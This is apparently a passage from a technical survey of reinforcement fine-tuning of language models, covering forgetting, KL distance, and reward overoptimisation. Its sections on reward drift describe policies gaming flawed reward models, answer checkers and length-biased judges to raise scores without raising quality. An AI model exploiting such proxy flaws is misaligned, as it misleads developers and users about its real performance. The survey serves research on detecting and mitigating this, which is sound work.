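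The total amount of internal change is a poorer guide. Huan and colleagues measured how far the average internal activity had moved from the base model's. On mathematics, the figure was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT. On tasks that need little reasoning, the figures were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, even though SFT did much worse on those tasks. The KL divergence of the outputs separated the two models more clearly. Which features change seems to matter more than how much changes overall.

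### Agents in unfamiliar environments

The comparisons so far mostly test whether RL does less damage than SFT, not how much damage RL does by itself. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this more directly by comparing the same agents before and after RFT. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: a shopping website (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

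Transfer within the same environment was strong. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the hard tasks. Transfer was weaker in search, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions. In most environments, training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards worked best.

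Little of the improvement carried over to other environments. On average, training raised the 7B model's score by about 41 points in the training environment and by 3.44 points in the other four. The 3B model gained about 51 points in the training environment and 3.32 in the others.

These small positive averages include many cases of forgetting. The two models were each trained separately in five environments and tested in the other four, and the score fell in 12 of the 40 combinations. The worst drop was in the 7B model's shopping score, which fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in the grid world. The shopping tasks did not change, so this is forgetting in the strict sense, and RFT caused it.

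Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the grid world listing the available actions at every step. They think the agent came to depend on this list and performed poorly without it. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, since the same training raised the 3B model's shopping score from 15.30 to 28.36.

Gains can also be limited to certain tasks, which an average doesn't show. Training on search raised the 7B model's shopping score from 28.59 to 47.07. Before training, an agent would paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, but afterwards it searched for the key details. Shopping and search share this skill, but household tasks don't need it, and the household score fell from 26.56 to 16.75 after the same training.

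Xi and colleagues then used RFT to train agents in one environment after another, and the agents kept much of what they had learned. An agent that learned shopping and then crafting scored 82.50 at crafting, slightly above the 80.88 of an agent trained on crafting alone, and its shopping score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Agents trained on sequences of five environments forgot more in the household and search tasks.

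Skills that an agent had picked up without training on them directly were easier to lose. Training on crafting alone had raised the shopping score to 38.30, but later training in the grid world lowered it to 23.0. A test of forgetting that covers only the environments from earlier training stages would miss this loss.

### When training selects a behaviour that was already there

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a mechanism by which RL can lower accuracy on questions that need exactly the same knowledge as the training questions. They start from a policy that is a weighted mixture:

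π_w(y|x) = w_1 · π_1(y|x) + … + w_N · π_N(y|x)

Each component is a conditional policy, a way of behaving that differs between kinds of prompt. For example, one component might answer questions about topic A and refuse those about topic B. Suppose that RL leaves the components alone and changes only the weights. If r_i is the average reward of component i on the training prompts, the average reward of the mixture is

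R = w_1 · r_1 + … + w_N · r_N

To keep the weights positive and make them add up to one, each w_i comes from an unrestricted number η_i: take the exponential of η_i and divide by the sum of all the exponentials. Moving uphill on R then changes η_i at the rate

w_i · (r_i − R)

The term in brackets is again an advantage, this time for a whole way of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every component with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If several components tie for the highest reward, the ratio of a heavier component's weight to a lighter one's keeps growing, because the rate is proportional to the weight.

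These formulas include only rewards on training prompts, so a component can refuse every other kind of question, or answer it wrongly, without losing weight.

To test this on a real model, they took multiple-choice science questions and labelled each one "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions under the two labels were identical. They then used SFT to teach a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model two personas. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The trained model responded as each persona about half the time. They then ran RL on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers.

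The model became Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. RL on label B had the mirror-image effect. (With half the answers coming from Alice, one would expect accuracy to double. The starting figure is too high because the evaluation always took the most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances. Preliminary runs with ordinary sampling went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

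The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on these questions, about the same as the final accuracy under label A. RL taught the model no science, but it made one existing behaviour certain and removed the other, which had included all the correct answers under label B.

The result also held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters. It held, too, when the two labels were paired with different kinds of material (reading comprehension for one and science questions for the other), and accuracy on whichever set RL left out fell to zero in every run.

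One objection is that SFT built the failure in, because neither persona would answer under both labels and RL had no good option to select. Barzdukas and colleagues say that their setting is small and artificial. Suppose a third persona answered correctly under both labels. On label A, it would earn the same reward as Alice, so RL on that label would favour whichever of the two started with more weight, even if the other was more useful. The outcome in a natural model therefore depends on which behaviours pretraining and SFT have made common, and we can't learn that from this experiment.

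The mechanism may still apply to some natural cases. In the grid world, reading the next move off a list earns as much reward as understanding the situation, and RL could strengthen that habit if the agent already had it. Xi and colleagues did not test this, and it would not explain why the 3B model improved.

Adding newer data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and gave the model personas that each answered questions up to a cut-off year and refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025, and then from 2026, moved the model to a later cut-off each time, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

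### Does the cause lie outside the model?

Yang and colleagues describe the outside cause of generalisation drift as a gap between the training data and the data the model later receives.

This description fits a fixed model with uneven abilities. In the two-task example, a model with accuracies of 0.9 on type 1 and 0.5 on type 2 does worse when users move from type 1 to type 2, even though the model hasn't changed. In concept drift terms, this is virtual drift, because the correct answer to each question stays the same.

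Forgetting doesn't fit the description. Elcock and colleagues gave the same tests before and after training, as did Xi and colleagues. In both cases, the parameters changed while the environment stayed the same. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 on type 2 also exists as soon as training ends, before any user has asked anything.

The data still affect whether an update does damage and whether the damage shows. The developer's choice of prompts determines which abilities the reward protects, and users' questions determine how much losing an ability affects them. If nobody ever asks a question of type 2, forgetting how to answer one does users no harm. But the change itself happens in training, and it would remain in the parameters even if the deployment data matched the training data perfectly.

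## What is reward drift?

Reward drift happens when the policy moves towards responses that the proxy reward scores too highly. It occurs on the training tasks themselves, whereas forgetting affects tasks that the reward leaves out. According to Lambert, the training reward in such a run usually keeps climbing while scores on outside evaluations peak and then decline.

Reward drift can happen even when the reward function stays fixed because, as Ackermann and colleagues explained, a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. RFT also favours some of the reward model's errors over others. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and RFT makes the same update in both cases. Underrating tends to do less damage, because training makes underrated responses rarer.

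### The toy case with a flawed reward

In the toy case, suppose that a reward model gives 1 to each of the correct responses, A and C, and 0 to D. It gives 1.5 to B, the persuasive wrong one. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum then produces these policies:

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 0.400 | 0.457 | 0.298 |
| B (wrong, persuasive) | 0.100 | 0.188 | 0.550 |
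| C (correct, rare) | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.149 |
| D (wrong) | 0.300 | 0.126 | 0.004 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Correct–wrong pairs that the proxy ranks correctly | 75% | 40% | 0.7% |

At β = 1, training has improved both the proxy reward and the accuracy, because it has removed more of D than it has added of B. At β = 0.25, the proxy reward is higher still, but the policy is less accurate than it was before training.

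The last row shows how often the proxy scores a correct response above a wrong one when we draw one of each from the policy. This is 75% at first, because three quarters of the wrong responses are D, and it falls to 0.7% once nearly all of them are B. The four scores are the same in every column, so the whole fall comes from the change in what the policy produces.

We can also work out where accuracy turns. Differentiating the logarithm of the optimum with respect to 1/β gives

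d log π*(y|x) / d(1/β) = r(x, y) − average r

The right-hand side is the advantage. A correct response scores 1, so its probability rises while the policy's average proxy reward is below 1 and falls once the average exceeds 1. Accuracy peaks at 0.688 when β is about 0.84, falls back to 0.60 when β is about 0.375, and approaches zero as β does, because the policy approaches giving only B. With the accurate reward from the earlier table, no response scores more than 1, so the average can't exceed 1 and accuracy never falls.

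### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people as the source of the true reward with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

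They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it does define a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward R, measured from its starting value:

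- Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b have different fitted values for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends down later. By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses all its gains at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses all its gains at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

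Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This check matters more than the others because it is easy to fit a curve after the fact. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold near that point.

Larger reward models gave a smaller b, so the gold reward declined less. More comparisons generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Of the two policies tested, the one with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their peak at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster.

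Why does the gold reward fall, when it could simply level off? If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward would bring

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward on average. With equal variances that is half a point. The gains are disappointing, but they never turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the distribution on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

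The gold model is also only a stand-in. Human labellers make mistakes, such as preferring an answer that merely looks right, and an experiment that treats their labels as correct cannot detect overoptimisation that exploits those mistakes.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Length is the most familiar feature to be over-rewarded, but this result suggests it can't be the only one.

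Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference, the average gain in true reward is at most

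σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from distance, because a policy close to its reference can't be very selective. The second comes from data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and tell us nothing about which of the others are good. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by only about σ√(2 log m), so the benefit of more data grows very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, then 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

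To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √log M curve when they added noise to the labels. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the √log M curve fit better. Slow growth is therefore well supported, but its exact form is less certain.

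The result suggests letting the policy's distance from its reference grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. This has yet to be tried in real training. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, leaving policy training and human preferences to future work.

Their proof also helps explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response gets the average score if the data contain no information about it. This proxy is right on average for any policy, so optimising it can't reduce the expected true reward. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must give unfamiliar responses high scores that the data do not justify, as in the toy case, where B gets 1.5.

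### Reshaping the scores

If exploitation shows up as unusually high scores, one remedy is to make very high scores worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues do this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), one of the works that Yang and colleagues cite for reward drift. They compare the score r of a response with the scores of M reference responses to the same prompt, and train on

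(1/M) · Σ σ( r − r_ref )

where σ is now the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that the reward model gives to the response beating that reference response, so the training reward is an estimated win rate. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference As Reward. They chose the logistic function because it has an upper limit of one, rises most steeply where the response and the reference are equally good, and flattens gradually above that.

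A correct response might score 4 points more than the reference response, and a wrong one 6 points more. In raw scores, going from 4 to 6 is worth half as much as going from 0 to 4. After shaping, the scores 0, 4 and 6 become 0.5, 0.982 and 0.998, so the second step is worth only about 3% as much as the first, and most of the incentive to switch to the wrong response is gone.

However, shaping keeps the scores in the same order because the logistic function always increases, so a response that the reward model ranks too high will still rank too high. In the toy case, all the scores are close together, where the function is nearly straight, so shaping would do almost nothing about B. The method suits a reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses but scores a few strange ones far too high.

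The other two works Yang and colleagues cite here, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Miao and colleagues, concern the reward model itself. Unlike shaping, a better reward model could in principle correct the ranking of B.

### Reweighting the reward during training

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, think the problem comes from reducing quality to a single number. When an answer becomes longer but less accurate, a single score can rise without showing the loss of accuracy. Their preference model instead compares responses on several dimensions at once. The main experiments used three, which corresponded roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

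The policy generates eight responses to a prompt. The algorithm compares each response with the other seven on three dimensions and averages the results for each dimension. It then normalises each average within the group, as GRPO does, and adds the three normalised values to get the advantage. Normalising each dimension separately prevents one from dominating the sum just because its raw numbers are larger.

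Umer and colleagues prove that a response which is better on one dimension and worse on the rest gets a lower advantage if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. This is a property of weighted sums, and a well-chosen single score could have it too. Normalising each dimension separately seems to matter more in practice. When they pooled the three dimensions before normalising, the average response grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens and the win rate fell by about 4 points.

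On top of this they add a controller for drift. At each step it computes each dimension's share of the total variance in the scores, and compares the shares with those at the start of training:

D(t) = KL( shares at step t ‖ shares at the start )

This KL divergence compares two lists of three numbers and does not measure how far the policy is from its reference. If D is above 0.2, the controller lowers the weight of any dimension whose share has grown, raises the weight of any whose share has shrunk, and strengthens the ordinary KL penalty. When D falls below 0.2, the weights and the penalty move back towards their starting values. If the shares start equal, D reaches 0.2 when one dimension accounts for about 65% of the variance. With the published settings, the first correction would multiply that dimension's weight by about 0.62 and the other two weights by about 1.19.

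Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five epochs (passes through the prompts), with and without the controller. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the benchmark corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
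|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Both runs peak at the second epoch and then decline when the controller is off, but stay within about a point of their best result when it is on. By the fifth epoch, the difference is 10.91 points for the smaller preference model and 8.65 for the larger.

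The difference is much smaller if we compare the best epoch of each run. With the larger preference model, the best score is 56.84 with the controller and 55.92 without it, so a developer who stopped the uncontrolled run after two epochs would have lost less than a point. With the smaller model, the loss would have been about 2.5 points. The controller's main benefit is that developers don't have to know when to stop, which would require a trustworthy outside evaluation.

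The size of the controller's effect before the fourth epoch is hard to explain. With the larger preference model and no controller, D was 0.04 at the end of the second epoch and 0.11 at the end of the third, well below the threshold of 0.2. A controller that never activated would have made no difference, yet the scores with and without it differ by 2 points at the second epoch and by 3.7 in the opposite direction at the third. D may have temporarily exceeded the threshold between these measurements, or some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Several runs of each setting would help distinguish these explanations.

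Umer and colleagues also tried other thresholds for three epochs. At 0.05 the score was 52.44, slightly worse than with no controller. They explain that useful training also concentrates the variance, for instance on accuracy when the prompts ask for facts, and an early correction undoes this. So a high D shows that the balance between dimensions has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The controller also can't detect an error that inflates all three dimensions in proportion, because their shares stay the same. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the preference model's errors and omissions.

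Most of the method's advantage over ordinary GRPO came from the preference model and how the method used it, not from the controller. After three epochs, GRPO with a single-score reward model of the same size reached 41.92, while the method reached 52.84 without the controller and 56.51 with it.

### Tests, answer checkers and model judges

A program that checks answers is not learned from training data, so it avoids the errors a reward model makes on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models", though he gives no rate for either.

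The toy case suggests one reason he might be right. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one. Suppose a checker accepts B by mistake, so that A, B and C all score 1 and D scores 0. B is now level with the correct responses instead of ahead of them, and as β falls, accuracy rises from 0.60 towards 0.86 without ever falling.

A tie still does harm. In this example, the pass rate rises from 70% to nearly 100%, but one in seven accepted responses is wrong throughout. The outcome can be much worse on a hard task. For example, a policy might solve a problem 1% of the time and pass the check with a wrong answer 5% of the time. In the limit, the optimal policy passes every time, and its accuracy rises from 1% to 17%. Five out of six accepted answers are still wrong, which can't be detected from the training reward.

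In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, when two behaviours earn the same reward and there is no KL penalty, the share of the more common one keeps growing relative to the other. On the hard problem, the wrong behaviour is the more common of the two that pass.

The example also shows that a rate of exploitation means little without its denominator. In the first checker example, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 14%, while the share of wrong answers that are accepted rises from 25% to nearly 100% because the wrong answers that the checker rejects disappear. Someone could report either number as the checker's error rate. Measuring either requires a stricter check, such as hidden tests or human review.

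Many tasks have no program that can check them, and developers may use another language model as the judge. A model judge is a learned reward again, with learned biases. The results from Umer and colleagues show how large such a bias can be. They compared their method with General Preference Optimization (GPO), an earlier method, using the same 2-billion-parameter preference model for both:

| Method | Average length (tokens) | Raw win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
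|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 2,582 | 48.25 | 37.74 |
| Umer and colleagues | 1,699 | 45.21 | 51.08 |

GPO is ahead by 3 points on the raw judgements but behind by 13 after the correction for length. The judge was not used in training, so neither policy had learned to exploit it directly. But a policy trained on the raw judgements could have earned a large reward simply by writing more. The correction covers length because people had already noticed that bias, and it would not remove one that nobody has identified.

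### Why the category blames the reward

Calling all this reward drift attributes the fault to the reward. The toy case partly supports this. At β = 0.25, the same optimisation gave an accuracy of 0.988 with accurate scores and 0.45 with the flawed ones. The experiments by Gao and colleagues also support it, since a larger reward model reduced the decline, while a larger policy left it almost unchanged.

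But the flaw does little harm until something makes the overrated responses common. Selecting strongly by the flawed score is enough to do this, even without training. In the same experiments, best-of-n sampling lowered the gold reward without changing any parameters.

Gao and colleagues calculate how much it should help to collect new comparisons during training. Suppose that developers do this and train a new reward model k times, at equal intervals along the way. If a and b stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by

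b · d · log k

All of this gain comes from reducing the downward bend, and the loss from simple noise remains. The gain is a prediction from the fitted curve, not an experimental result.

Work on image generators suggests that reward hacking can get worse if the reference model also changes during training. Some methods regularly update the reference model towards the current policy. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that if the reference follows too closely, the policy can drift a little further at each update, which makes it more likely to exploit errors in the reward. They add a penalty for distance from the original model and report less reward hacking on preference measures that they had not used in training.

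Yang and colleagues classify the cause of reward drift as external, although their definition mentions the policy as well as the reward model. A separate reward model or a test suite is outside the policy. In DPO, however, the reward is implicit in the policy, so the reward's errors are in the policy's parameters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same curve describes what happens with DPO and with a separate reward model.

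## When is distance from the reference model a problem?

Policy deviation, the distance between the trained policy and its reference model, can be large without doing any harm and small while doing a lot. Four policies from the toy case show this:

| Policy | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct) | D (wrong) | Accuracy | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swapped | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
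| Only correct answers, in the reference ratio | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Flawed reward, β = 0.25 | 0.298 | 0.550 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The policy closest to the reference is the least accurate, and the one furthest away is perfect.

The second row is the limit of the KL-regularised optimum as β approaches zero, when only correct answers earn reward. No other perfect policy is closer to the reference. In general, if the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a policy must move at least −log p nats from it to reach perfect accuracy. This minimum is 0.51 nats for p = 0.6 and 4.6 nats for p = 0.01, so the policy has to move furthest on prompts the reference mostly fails.

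The KL penalty increases with this distance whether or not the distance does harm. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.988 on the toy prompt, but only from 0.01 to 0.36 on the hard one. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy has almost perfect accuracy on both. A penalty that small hardly changes the policy that training should reach, although it may slow progress towards it.

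### Estimating and controlling KL

The simple estimate of KL, the average of log(π/π_ref) over rollouts, is noisy, and a single rollout can give a negative value even though KL divergence is never negative. Pu and colleagues use a common alternative, the k3 estimator:

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

The ratio π_ref/π averages one over the policy's own rollouts, so the extra terms in k3 cancel on average. The k3 estimate is also never negative. For the swapped policy, both estimates average 0.42 nats, but k3 reduces the standard deviation per rollout from 0.89 to 0.50.

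However, k3 can be misleading when the policy has almost stopped giving a particular response. In the earlier example, where A rose to 0.599 and C fell to 0.001, the true KL is 0.24 nats. Over four fifths of the k3 average comes from C, which appears about once in a thousand rollouts. A batch without C therefore gives an estimate of about 0.04. The simple estimate does better here because nearly all of its average comes from A.

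Early RLHF work adjusted β during training. According to Lambert, the first RLHF paper on language models set a target KL and raised β by at most 2% per update whenever the measured KL was above it. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double. Most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty, and watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A rising curve is normal. Lambert shows a healthy run with β = 0 in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased.

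### Does distance predict forgetting?

Distance from the reference model might indicate how much a model has lost on other tasks, even if distance alone doesn't indicate its accuracy on the training task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point, as measured on the new task, and that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it moves the model less.

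They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. RL had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay close to the reference model had to come from RL itself. The balance between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. At the same performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their ability on unrelated benchmarks.

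Testing the explanation took many more runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier. They trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the model could label a 4 as a 0 or an 8, and many different policies could score perfectly, as they can in language tasks.

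They fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor:

| Predictor, small classifier | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π_0 ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π_0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

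The best predictor was the KL divergence averaged over responses from the starting model, π_0. The RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's responses instead, and that version predicted almost as well. In the language models, the best predictor explained 71% of the variation.

A correlation between distance and forgetting could arise because another feature of SFT causes both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore found the perfect labelling of the digits that was closest to the starting model and used it for SFT. This version forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. In the small classifier, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the model learned, and the training algorithm mattered only because it affected that distribution.

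Jing and colleagues apply a similar idea to supervised training on other models' answers. Their method raises the probability of each demonstrated token to a minimum and scales down all the others proportionally. This is the smallest change, measured by KL, that reaches the minimum. If A, B, C and D were single tokens, with A demonstrated and a minimum of 0.7, the training target would be 0.7, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. In ordinary SFT, it would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. They report better retention, which is consistent with the claim about distance, but they did not vary distance on its own.

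### Why RL tends to stay close

RL differs from SFT in training on the policy's own outputs and in learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry task in four ways:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own current outputs | Simplified RL | GRPO |
| Fixed outputs from other sources | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

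Both methods in the top row reached the same accuracy as the other two, with less movement and less forgetting. Adding wrong answers made little difference.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model. In the proof, each cycle first discards the wrong rollouts, which leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. In the toy case, this gives A and C in a ratio of two to one, which is the closest perfect policy. Training then fits the policy to these rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

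The proof applies only when the policy fits the filtered rollouts almost exactly in each cycle, but ordinary training takes small steps. Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable number per response and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. A gets a larger update than C because it occurs more often. When accuracy reaches 99%, A makes up about 94% of the correct answers, and the KL is 0.68 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.46 for that accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues found this effect for behaviours with equal reward.

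So RL does not have to find the nearest solution, and the classifier trained on the closest labelling beat RL. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The evidence that RL usually stays closer to the reference model than SFT does comes mainly from the experiments.

### A second study agrees about the data but not the distance

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and RL at about the same time. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other tasks, along with mathematics and safety. The results for the largest Llama model show the pattern:

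| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The figures are percentage points, and a negative loss means a small improvement. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimates learned less but also forgot little. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues conclude that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the policy's own current outputs.

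The training outputs have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch. Generating answers once per epoch is also much more efficient than generating them for every update.

The theory in *RL's Razor* does not easily explain the forgetting after SFT on the initial model's answers. Once filtered for correctness, those answers are samples from the perfect policy closest to the initial model, so the SFT target was nearby. Yet on IFEval, this training moved the smallest Llama model 52.4 nats from its starting point, compared with 2.6 nats for GRPO. One possible reason is that the model was trained on at most five answers per prompt and learned those particular answers, not the distribution they came from.

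Chen and colleagues also directly tested the link between distance and forgetting on the two smaller models. GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six. On MMLU, for example, Qwen lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 nats and 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2 nats. Across all the runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

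Pooling the tasks makes this a hard test. KL reached hundreds of nats on Countdown for both kinds of SFT and was far lower on the other tasks, so each task could have its own curve relating KL to forgetting. That would lower the overall correlation but would not explain reversals within a task. Some of those reversals may be noise, since one pair differs by only 1.1 points of forgetting and each KL estimate uses 100 examples.

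Their own explanation is based on the shape of the distribution. SFT has to cover every demonstrated answer, whereas RL can concentrate on answers that already work. In a simulation with bell curves, RL therefore forgot more than SFT when the policy had a single peak, but not when it had separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task. With two peaks, RL moved the new one and left the old one largely unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old one. When the new task was too far from either peak, RL began to forget too.

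The two studies therefore agree on what protects old abilities but not on how it does so. The experiment with chosen labels is good evidence that distance causes forgetting in a small classifier. In language models, distance distinguishes RL from SFT but poorly predicts which of two SFT runs will forget more.

### Most token choices barely change

A single KL figure also doesn't show where in a response the policy has changed. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of it trained with RLVR, one using the SimpleRL recipe and the other using DAPO, which has looser clipping and no KL penalty. At each token position in the RL model's answers to AIME questions, they measured the difference between its next-token distribution and the base model's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

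The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT changed many more positions. The DAPO result shows that a policy can keep most of its token choices even when it is trained without a divergence penalty. The comparison with SimpleRL does not isolate the penalty's effect, though, because the recipes also differ in other ways.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They let one model write the answer and, where the two models disagreed strongly, took the next token from the other. The preprint of *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives these results for AIME 2024:

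| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

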